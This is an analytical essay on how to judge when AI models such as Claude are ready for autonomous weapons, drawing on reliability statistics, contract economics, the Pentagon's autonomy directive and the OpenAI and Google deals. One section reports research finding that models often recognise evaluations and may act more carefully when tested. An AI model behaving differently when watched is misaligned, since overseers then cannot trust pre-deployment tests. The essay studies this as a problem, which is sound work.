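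The directive requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It contains no figure, but it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so figures may exist elsewhere. In civil aviation, the US regulator publicly aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). Amodei's statement has no comparable figure. As for the other AI laboratories, Shoker and Dorsey wrote in August 2026 that the tests used to decide whether a leading model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or support for military decisions.

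### How many trials would be enough

Suppose the parties did agree on a number, and required a weapon to fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attacks. A weapon that fails exactly that often has a 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup> chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure. For 10,000 trials that chance is about 37 percent, so passing them all would not prove much. It drops to 5 percent only after about 30,000 trials.

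If a weapon completes 30,000 trials without failing, the testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. This means a weapon with that failure rate or a higher one would pass such a test at most 5 percent of the time. If the weapon fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total for the same confidence. If the 10 million drones that Amodei imagined just met this standard and each made one attack, about 1,000 attacks would still go wrong.

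Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 divided by *n*. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a drug trial has suffered a suspected side effect. But *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. For a weapon, that means finding out whom it hit. This is easy on a test range with dummy targets, but in a war investigators may never learn whether the dead were combatants.

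In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) studied the same problem for self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a company would have to drive the cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take a hundred cars more than 12 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would have to find other ways to demonstrate safety. For the aviation target, the rule of three gives 3 billion flight hours, so engineers cannot rely on test flights alone and must also analyze the design.

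By comparison, 30,000 trials is a manageable number, at least in simulation. It is harder to make the trials representative of war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. It may then do badly in the tropics, and repeatedly adjusting it until it passes in Europe can make this worse. An enemy also changes the conditions on purpose. Once an army learns how a drone recognizes its tanks, it will disguise them, and the measured failure rate will no longer apply. The directive requires tests against adversaries who adapt, but testers can only try the tricks they think of.

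The results also apply only to the version tested. The department requires more testing after software changes, and a new senior review if an approved weapon changes substantially. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that the directive does not define a "substantial" update or specify how often developers should re-evaluate a model they keep retraining. If every update required another 30,000 trials, a company that releases a new model every few months might never finish testing one before replacing it.

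Starting again from zero may be too strict. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, argued that it is more realistic to ask how much test driving adds to people's existing confidence in a car. Nobody builds a car without taking many precautions. Likewise, some trust in an old version of a weapon could carry over to a new one, if engineers understand what they changed. This is a bigger assumption for a large neural network than for new brakes, because retraining can change behavior that nobody meant to change.

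### What tests of language models have shown

Most published evidence about the reliability of large language models comes from civilian tasks. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks for AI agents, systems that carry out work by taking actions. They measured whether an agent behaves the same way each time, handles small changes, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it fails.

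Their consistency measure shows why average accuracy is not enough. Suppose one agent has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both are 90 percent accurate. For each task, the researchers double the success rate, subtract one and square the result, then average over all the tasks. The first agent scores 0.64 and the second scores a perfect 1. A commander could learn not to give the second agent the task it fails, but could not predict which tasks the first agent would fail.

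The researchers found that across two years of model releases, large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. This is a reason not to assume that a much smarter Claude would satisfy Amodei's condition. But the tasks did not involve weapons, and the researchers did not test deliberate attacks, which would probably make the results worse. They also kept harm out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it in could make an agent that is safe 99 percent of the time and catastrophic the rest look good.

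Anthropic itself has had difficulty deciding whether a model has passed a capability threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was built on if-then commitments. On 24 February 2026, two days before Amodei's statement on weapons, Anthropic (2026) published a new version of the policy. The company admitted that one reason for the rewrite was that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed it.

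Anthropic described biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick, easy tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high either, since a person would still have to do the laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

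Tests of whether a model is ready for use in weapons could easily be similarly inconclusive. A model might pass every convenient test while nobody can say how it would perform in battle. When Anthropic was unsure about biological risks, it added the extra safeguards anyway, at what it calls a reasonable cost. The equally cautious response to an ambiguous weapons test would be to keep refusing the sale. That could cost the company much more, so its caution over biology is only modest evidence that it would be cautious about weapons.

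A model may also notice that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, against 92 percent for the human comparison group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts, concluded that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less dependable.

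A model may recognize a test without behaving differently in it. Different behavior under testing is hardly a concern for a simple image classifier that looks for tanks, but it matters for a general-purpose model like Claude, because the calculation about 30,000 trials assumes that the model will behave in battle as it did in the trials. That assumption fails if the model is more careful when it detects a test, however many trials it passed. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that language models would currently add much to autonomous weapons, and expect that using them would greatly increase the testing needed. A narrow system built for one kind of target may therefore be ready long before Claude is.

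### Facts that a court cannot check

Even if Anthropic and the department could both tell whether Claude was ready, they might be unable to prove it to anyone else. Economists call a fact observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court or another outsider. For example, a restaurant owner and a chef may both know that the chef has become careless, but the owner might struggle to prove it in court. Similarly, engineers from both sides could spend a year testing Claude and all conclude that it fails in smoke, but a judge would then face classified data and expert witnesses who disagreed about the statistics.

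Oliver Hart and John Moore studied this situation in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). In their model, a buyer and a seller both learn what a product is worth and what it costs to make, but a court can see only whether they traded and what the buyer paid. Their contract can set one price if they trade and another if they do not, but it cannot usefully say "trade if the product is worth more than it costs". A clause that required Anthropic to supply Claude for weapons if and only if it was reliable enough would have the same defect. A court could see whether Anthropic had supplied Claude, but unless it could also tell whether Claude was reliable enough, it would not know whether supplying Claude or refusing to supply it had broken the contract.

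Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not say what happens in every situation that may arise. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that owning an asset includes the right to decide any use of it that the contract leaves open. When a readiness condition cannot be verified, the right to decide whether it has been met can therefore matter more than its wording.

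Courts can do more than these models imply. In the case about the Chevrolet plant, a jury could consider whether a reasonable owner would have accepted the aluminum walls. The parties can also replace an unverifiable condition with one a court can check, such as 30,000 trials without a failure under a written procedure. But the company would then work to pass the trials, and it might do so without making the weapon reliable in war.

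Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a deeper objection in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). If both parties know the truth, a contract can give them an incentive to reveal it, and the court only has to enforce the payments. John Moore and Rafael Repullo had already designed mechanisms that do this. In a simplified version, suppose some software is worth $20 million to the department if it is reliable enough for weapons, and $12 million for office work if it is not. The parties want the price to match the value, so that the company has a reason to improve the software.

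The department reports whether the software is reliable. If it reports "reliable", it pays $20 million. If it reports "unreliable", it pays $12 million unless the company challenges the report. After a challenge, the department pays a $15 million fine and may then buy the software for $16 million. If it buys, the company receives the fine. If it declines, the company also pays a $15 million fine, and both fines go to a third party.

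Suppose the software is reliable but the department reports that it is not. If the company challenges the report, the department loses the $15 million fine whatever it does next, so it will still pay $16 million for software worth $20 million, leaving it with a net loss of $11 million. If the software is unreliable, the department will decline to pay $16 million for something worth $12 million, and the company will have to pay its own $15 million fine for a false challenge. Both sides therefore do best by being honest, and the court never has to evaluate the software.

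Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that the parties may be unable to stop themselves from renegotiating the terms later. In the example, the department could lie, decline the $16 million offer, and then suggest a new deal. Both sides would rather trade than let software worth $20 million go to waste. If supplying it costs the company nothing and they bargain as equals, they will settle on $10 million. Because that is less than $16 million, the department would decline the offer even though the software is reliable, and the company would pay the fine for a correct challenge. The company would foresee this and not challenge, so the department could safely lie.

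Lowering the offer from $16 million to $8 million would fix this mechanism, because the department would then prefer the offer to a new deal whenever the software was reliable. But Hart and Moore showed that when a transaction is complicated enough and the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, even the best contract may be hardly better than no contract. A contract for AI weapons would be complicated, and Anthropic and the department could agree to amend it at any time.

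These mechanisms also require both parties to know the truth. Aghion and colleagues showed in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation under Information Perturbations* (2012) that even very small doubts about the facts can make honest reporting break down. The doubts about a model would be large in a zone of ambiguity. The mechanism in the example also depends on a conflict of interest, since the company challenges a false report only because the report costs it money. If both sides wanted Claude declared ready, neither the mechanism nor a lawsuit would help.

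## Who decides that the condition is met

The parties can avoid some of this trouble by naming someone to decide whether the condition is met. A court then has to find out only what the decider concluded, which is much easier than finding out whether a weapon works. But a decider who knows little about the technology will usually follow the advice of someone who knows more, and the contract may not mention that adviser.

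### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole analyzed this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They called the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose a project. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither wants to pick one blindly. Each can work to find out what the projects are worth, and the harder they work, the more likely they are to find out. If the boss learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns them, she accepts his proposal, as long as their interests are close enough that his favorite project is better for her than doing nothing.

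Suppose the department has the formal right to declare Claude ready for a weapon. Its own testers have a 30 percent chance of finding out whether Claude is ready, and Anthropic's engineers, working separately, have an 80 percent chance. The department then decides on its own knowledge in 30 percent of cases. In another 56 percent (80 percent of the remaining 70), only Anthropic knows, and the department follows its advice if it trusts the company. In the last 14 percent, neither knows. If the department trusts Anthropic, the company therefore has real authority almost twice as often as the department, even though it has no formal right to decide.

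The department could try to regain control by testing more, but that would give Anthropic less reason to test. If the department doubles its chance of learning the truth to 60 percent, Anthropic's findings matter only 40 percent of the time instead of 70. If Anthropic cuts its effort in proportion, its own chance of learning the truth falls to about 46 percent. The chance that at least one side knows the truth then falls from 86 to 78 percent, despite the department's extra testing. For this reason, a boss sometimes does better to give a well-informed subordinate the formal right to decide as well.

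The model fits the weapons dispute imperfectly, because Anthropic is not the department's subordinate and can refuse to sell. There is also very little information to share yet. Anthropic told the court that nobody has trained or tested Claude for this use, so real authority would probably go to whoever ran the first serious tests. Amodei's offer to work jointly on prototypes is therefore more important than it may have looked.

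### What each possible decider knows and wants

Anthropic knows how it trained Claude, how earlier versions failed and what changed in the latest update. It does not know which sensors the weapon would carry, what orders its operators would have, or how often existing weapons hit the wrong people. The department knows more about all three. If "ready" means at least as good as existing weapons, as Horowitz suggested, neither side can make the comparison without the other's records. The company knows even less about oversight, Amodei's second condition, because it cannot see how a classified chain of command works in practice.

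A supplier has an obvious reason to call its product ready once a customer wants to buy it. OpenAI has already judged whether its own systems were ready, though for classified work in general and not for weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company had held back from a classified contract because it "did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready". It reached an agreement on 27 February, the day after Amodei published his refusal. OpenAI said it had been working hard on the safeguards, so the timing may be a coincidence. But the announcement contains no test results, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI reached the agreement because its safeguards had improved or because the opportunity had become more attractive.

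The department is in a hurry. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November 2026 set a target of 1 October 2027 for the new command to begin operating. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and the two officials setting it up report directly to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. An official who finds that a weapon isn't ready will be delaying one of the secretary's main projects.

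The military suffers when its own weapons fail. A drone that mistakes friendly troops for the enemy kills the department's people, and a drone that misses wastes an attack. Horowitz said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he was not so worried about a new version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, because he trusts the military to put reliability first. His argument is weaker for a weapon that hits its targets but also kills foreign civilians, because the department has less to lose from that failure, particularly if nobody can establish afterwards who the dead were.

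An outside body would have less reason to prefer either answer, but it would start with the least information. It would need access to the model, the weapon and classified records of how soldiers use it, and both sides have reasons to withhold some of this. Without that access, it would have only formal authority and would approve whatever the better-informed side recommended.

The department has a partial substitute in its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. But Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's money by two-thirds. The same request includes $54.6 billion for the department's autonomous warfare group, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. In Aghion and Tirole's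 terms, a cut to testing lowers the department's chance of learning the truth for itself, so it would have to rely more on what its suppliers tell it, even though the administration objects to companies having a say in military decisions.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI published only an excerpt from its contract. One of the company's three "red lines" is that nobody may use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract clause is narrower. It lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

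Under the last condition, the clause does not stop OpenAI's model from directing a weapon unless a law, regulation or policy requires human control of that weapon. The department's policy on autonomous weapons is the directive on autonomy, as the next part of the excerpt notes. The directive doesn't ban these weapons but requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that a commander can exercise this judgment by deciding when, where and why to launch the weapon, without controlling it manually. So the clause may have ruled out rather little on the day OpenAI signed it.

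The parties could write a firmer limit when they wanted one. On 2 March they added a sentence that forbids the department to use the system "intentionally" to spy on Americans at home. The sentence begins by invoking applicable law, but another addition makes clear that the department understands this limit to prohibit deliberate tracking, even with data it has bought. OpenAI announced no similar change to the weapons clause.

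Besides the clause, OpenAI says that it will provide the models only through the cloud, keep "full discretion" over the software that screens how people use them, and involve its own security-cleared staff. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the contract does not cover. A weapon that keeps its data link could avoid this limit by using the cloud models, but OpenAI could still notice and block that use. These arrangements give the company some real authority, even though the department's policy sets the formal standard. However, they appear in OpenAI's description of the agreement and not in the clauses it published, so outsiders can't check how firmly the contract protects them.

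Google's agreement, which followed in April 2026, is harder to examine because the public knows its terms only from press reports, the first of them in The Information. According to The Next Web, the contract permits "any lawful government purpose" but states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". The restriction expressly includes target selection, so in that respect it is broader than OpenAI's clause. But "should not" is weaker than "will not", and the reported text does not define "appropriate" or specify who decides whether oversight is appropriate.

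The department might decide, for example, that five seconds of human attention to each target was appropriate. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation has asked Congress for a similar "five-second rule" as a minimum. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reported that proposal and a complaint from Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, that Google "can't veto usage".

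| Term | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| How the public knows it | Excerpt published by OpenAI, plus its own description | Press reports |
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Limit on weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | "Should not" be used for them without "appropriate human oversight and control" |
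| Safety settings | OpenAI says it has full discretion | Google reportedly agreed to adjust them at the government's request |
| View of how the military uses the model | OpenAI says it can check, with automatic classifiers and cleared staff | None on classified networks, according to The Next Web |

If the reports are right, the department has both kinds of authority over its use of Google's models. It judges what oversight is appropriate, and only it can see what happens. Google can still decline to build things. In February 2026 it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for drone swarms. The company cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. A supplier can refuse custom work in this way, but that is of little help once the customer has a general-purpose model and can find new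 uses for it.

### Whether OpenAI's contract fixes the law

A limit that depends on department policy lasts only as long as the policy does. OpenAI addressed this worry by saying that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limit. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

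Howard and Versweyveld (2026) replied in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording does not fix the law at the date of signing. A permission for "all lawful purposes" normally covers whatever is lawful when the customer acts. Parties can fix the law with a "freezing clause", found mainly in international investment agreements, but OpenAI published no such clause. Several lawyers read the contract the same way. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI pointed out that the department can change its own policies "whenever it wants".

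OpenAI's best reply is that the excerpt cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, and says that any use of AI in autonomous weapons "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing". A court could read this as a promise to test to the 2023 standard, though Howard and Versweyveld think it merely describes the policy then in force. Both readings are possible, but the date appears only in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control, which is the more important point, refers to "Department policy" with no date, so the objection is stronger there.

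Howard and Versweyveld also cite Supreme Court cases to show that a contract cannot tie the government's hands. In one, a railroad gave an injured couple free passes for life in 1871. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the court ruled in 1911 that the railroad could no longer honor the promise. The case supports less than they suggest, because Congress had forbidden what the contract required, whereas the worry about OpenAI is that the department will allow itself more than before. A customer can promise to do less than the law allows, just as a tenant can agree not to keep a dog although dogs are legal. If the contract had clearly said "no autonomous weapons", a looser directive would not have changed the meaning of those words.

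*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) is closer to the dispute. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators got healthy savings banks to take over failing ones, which owed more than they owned. To persuade them, the regulators let the buyers record the shortfall as an asset called goodwill and count it toward the capital that banks must hold. In 1989 Congress largely ended this treatment. That left some of the merged banks with too little capital, and regulators seized two of the three that sued.

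As Howard and Versweyveld emphasize, the new law applied in spite of the contracts, and a clause requiring the banks to obey "applicable" law did not preserve the old rules. But the banks won the case. Seven of the nine justices held that the government had broken its contracts and was liable for damages. Justice Souter's lead opinion treated the agreements as a way of sharing risk. The government had promised to bear the cost if a change in the law took away the goodwill, not to keep the law the same. Such a promise, he wrote, "does not strip the Government of its legislative sovereignty".

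The government had also relied on the sovereign acts doctrine, under which it is not liable as a party to a contract when its public and general acts as a sovereign interfere with that contract. In a 1925 case, a man who had bought silk from the army could not recover the money he lost when a government freight embargo delayed delivery while prices fell. The defense failed in *Winstar*. Souter reasoned that an act is not "public and general" if a substantial part of its effect is to release the government from its own promises.

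A new weapons directive could fall on either side of this line. It looks general because it would apply to the whole military, but if the department wrote it to escape its suppliers' terms, it would look more like the 1989 law. Military orders can count as sovereign acts. In *Conner Bros. Construction Co. v. Geren* (2008), a federal appeals court refused to compensate a builder the army had shut out of a base after the attacks of September 11.

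All this matters only if the department made a promise. The banks in *Winstar* could point to specific contract terms about goodwill. If the unpublished part of OpenAI's contract has a similar term, the department could still change its policy, but it might owe damages for acting on the new one. If the contract only requires the department to follow its policies, changing them doesn't breach the contract.

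Even if OpenAI won this point completely, it would gain less than it seems, because the 2023 policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. The department would have to follow the 2023 procedure for approving them, so OpenAI's limit would be only as strict as that procedure.

### How the 2023 directive works

The directive is the closest thing to an official readiness condition for American autonomous weapons. It specifies who decides and what evidence they need, while Amodei's statement specified neither. By default, a weapon that needs approval may not be used until it is approved.

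The process begins with testing. A weapon has to work against an enemy who adapts and finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must stop or request an operator's input. Testers have to look for unexpected behavior when the parts of the system work together, and confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct its mistakes.

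The most autonomous weapons must then pass a senior review twice. Before formal development, three officials have to approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for people who are not targets, that there is a plan for realistic tests, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

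The second review comes before fielding, when the military puts the weapon into operational use. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the reviewers now look for results instead of plans. They must verify, for example, that tests covered likely enemy tricks, that operators have suitable training, and that someone will watch for changes in how and where troops use the weapon. Every reviewer has to agree, so any of them can block fielding, but they all work under the defense secretary. The working group that advises them is open only to federal employees and service members, so a supplier's engineers cannot join, even if they know the model well.

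Many weapons are exempt from this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because an operator chooses their targets. So are supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people. The 2023 version added supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles, under the same condition. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that "defending" was "doing a ton of work" in this exemption. A robot dog that carries supplies could have an autonomous gun to protect itself, and if it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fire at them. The tanks would count as equipment, even though they would usually have people inside.

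The directive also excludes cyber operations and anything that isn't a weapon system, so it may not cover software that drafts a target list for human officers. The House version of this year's defense bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Finally, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", which the directive does not define. A waived weapon must still be tested, but without three senior officials to judge the results. A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the department to tell Congress's defense committees about any waiver within 30 days after issuing it, so the military could use the weapon before Congress hears of the waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the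 waiver will last, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a department spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required the review. By 2023 the department would no longer comment on the review of "any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A record without rejections could mean that program managers drop weak proposals early, that most weapons fit an exemption, or that reviewers approve whatever reaches them. Some legislators may know more than the public, because the department must report to Congress each year until 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

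No frontier model is publicly known to have gone through this process for use in a weapon. The department is not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Until then, the department had to reissue, update or cancel it only once every ten years. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the first time the directive has been on a fixed cycle tied to changing technology.

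Annual review makes sense because AI changes so quickly, but the meaning of a contract that relies on department policy could then change every year. The memorandum sets competing aims for the new policy. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also make sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", which leaves each agency to set the requirements and conditions. It also calls for standard test methods within 120 days and for a test range for national security uses of AI. If the department builds these, it could learn much more about its suppliers' models.

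A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, sent Hegseth six questions and requested answers by 26 June. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and how the department was balancing speed against the danger that enemies would manipulate the weapons. He also asked whether adversaries might provoke accidents so that allies would close their bases to American forces, and whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory. The other two questions were about safeguards for local civilians and which staff were responsible for reducing civilian harm. He did not ask how often the department would allow a weapon to fail.

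Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him in mid-June. A department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The official may have meant that a human always decides to switch the weapon on. If so, the department would say a human is in the loop even when the weapon is one Amodei would probably call fully autonomous.

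Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the update as still pending on 24 July. It is unclear whether the department has issued a new version since. The law requires it to notify the defense committees of any change, and explain the reasons, within 30 days.

### Elected government and self-certification

The government argues that it should decide mainly because it is accountable to the public. According to the memorandum, public trust in the military comes from "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but not the directors of an AI company. A company that decides when a weapon is ready could also withhold it for its own reasons, and the next supplier might have different views. Commanders would then have to consider the views of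 several companies' boards when making plans, and could lose a tool in the middle of a war.

The memorandum therefore tells agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on. It also bars companies from materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety software, since software that can block a forbidden use can "prevent use of" the system. The wording may allow controls that the government has approved, but then OpenAI would not have full discretion.

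This argument is much stronger against a company that switches off a working system than against one that refuses to supply it. A refusal leaves the government free to buy from a competitor or build its own model, which the memorandum expressly allows. The government buys many things on conditions the seller sets, and nobody thinks this gives the seller command of the armed forces. A refusal becomes a real constraint on elected government only if no other supplier can do the job, and OpenAI and Google had both signed contracts by the end of April.

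Elected government also includes Congress, and Amodei wanted Congress to decide in the long run. A law has more democratic legitimacy than a directive that officials can rewrite in 90 days. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would put the existing review into law, require ways for a human to intervene and stop a weapon, and create a register of failures and near misses. The bill would still require only "appropriate" human judgment. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate bill had only cleared committee.

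Critics of the department's position can accept all of this and still object that a user should not certify its own readiness. A learner driver doesn't mark her own test, even if she owns the car and will pay for any damage. The department would be judging weapons it wants, to its own deadlines, with evidence few outsiders can see. Elections are a weaker check here than on most policies, because many of the people at risk are foreign civilians who cannot vote. By its own terms, the memorandum also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so these civilians could not sue the department for ignoring its promise of reliable systems.

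The department can fairly answer that it has always tested its own weapons, and that letting Anthropic decide would only replace the user's self-certification with the seller's. Dividing the decision would resolve part of the disagreement. Elected officials could set the number of mistaken attacks that is acceptable in exchange for a military advantage, since this is a political question that a company has no special claim to answer. People who gain nothing from the result could then measure how many mistakes the weapon makes, because that is a factual question and winning an election does not help anyone answer it.

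Amodei's second condition, oversight, is harder to divide in this way. He asked who could say no to a small group commanding millions of drones. If the department decides whether that oversight is adequate, the people giving the orders will be judging the restraints on their own power.

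## Why a conditional promise weakens under pressure

Readiness is judged some time after the company makes its promise, and by then the company may want something different. It can be sincere when it announces a limit and still find, a few years later, that it would do better to drop it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with governments in mind, but their reasoning applies to anyone who cannot bind themselves to keep a promise.

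### Time inconsistency

Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once a town stands on the plain, the dams are worth their cost, and a government that cares about its citizens will build them. People expect this, so they settle on the plain anyway. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used this example to explain what economists now call time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes.

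The problem in the example arises even though the government wants exactly what its citizens want and nothing unexpected happens. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences emphasized this in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), when it awarded the two economists a Nobel prize. A promise about the future is useful because it changes what people do now. Once they have acted, the government no longer has that reason to keep the promise.

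Kydland and Prescott showed this for the general two-period case. People act in the first period according to the policy they expect in the second. A government that could fix its later policy in advance would take that effect into account, but one that waits until the second period will ignore it because people have already acted. The two policies are the same only if people's early decisions do not depend on the later policy, or if those decisions do not affect anyone's welfare.

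They made the same argument about inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal rate only when prices rise faster than people expect. Suppose the normal rate is 5 percent, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. If people expect stable prices, the government can create 4 percent inflation and cut unemployment to 3 percent. Once people expect 4 percent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 percent but the inflation remains. If the government then stopped the inflation without first convincing people that it would, unemployment would rise to 7 percent.

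Anthropic's refusal to power fully autonomous weapons could be time inconsistent in this way. The refusal may attract engineers who don't want to build weapons and customers who approve of the policy, and both choose Anthropic partly because of what they expect it to do later. But once an engineer has moved across the country, or a customer has built its software around Claude, leaving is expensive. When a large weapons contract comes along, Anthropic will keep much of what the refusal earned even if it accepts. Engineers and customers who foresee this will discount the refusal from the start. That hurts Anthropic even if it is sincere, because it gives up the weapons revenue and gains little trust in return.

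A readiness condition allows the policy to change, so lifting the limit is not always inconsistent with the promise. The danger is that whoever made the promise will be tempted to lift the limit before the technology is ready.

Patents, another of Kydland and Prescott's examples, show that a temporary restriction can survive this kind of temptation. Once a useful drug exists, the public would gain most if every manufacturer could copy it immediately, but companies would then have less reason to develop the next one. Governments therefore forbid copying until a fixed number of years has passed. This is also a "not until" rule, and it helps that anybody can check when a patent expires.

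### A small model of the weapons line

The importance of checking is easier to see in a simple model. Let *g* be what a company gains by allowing the refused use, including revenue and any punishment it avoids by agreeing. *L* is the loss the company itself bears if the system is not ready, for example from accidents and lawsuits. *K* is the harm to the company if people see that it has broken its word, and *q* is the probability that outsiders can tell a false declaration of readiness from a true one.

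A company that keeps refusing neither gains nor loses anything. If it falsely declares the system ready, it gains *g*, loses *L*, and has a chance *q* of also losing *K*. Before the system is ready, the company will therefore keep its limit if *g* is no more than *L* + *qK*.

Suppose *g* is 5.5, *K* is 5, and *L* is 1 before the system is ready and 0 afterwards. These numbers are illustrative, and the unit could be hundreds of millions of dollars. The table compares three limits: a condition that outsiders can check perfectly, a permanent ban, and a vague condition such as "reliable enough", where outsiders have a 10 percent chance of catching a false claim that the system is ready. Breaking the ban always costs *K*, because outsiders can tell that any sale breaks it, whether or not the system is ready.

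| Limit | Cost of breaking it before readiness | Before readiness, *g* = 5.5 | After readiness, *g* = 5.5 | Before readiness, *g* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable condition (*q* = 1) | 1 + 5 = 6 | Holds | Company lifts it as promised | Fails |
| Permanent ban | 1 + 5 = 6 | Holds | Company breaks it, since that costs only 5 | Fails |
| Vague condition (*q* = 0.1) | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Fails at once | Already gone | Fails |

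A checkable condition does better than a permanent ban here because the company never has to break its word. Under the ban, the company loses its safety reason for refusing once the system works, and its reputation alone is not worth 5.5, so it breaks the ban. That might also make people doubt its other promises, such as a refusal to assist mass surveillance. This is a good argument for "not until it is ready" over "never" if the company has no other objection to the use.

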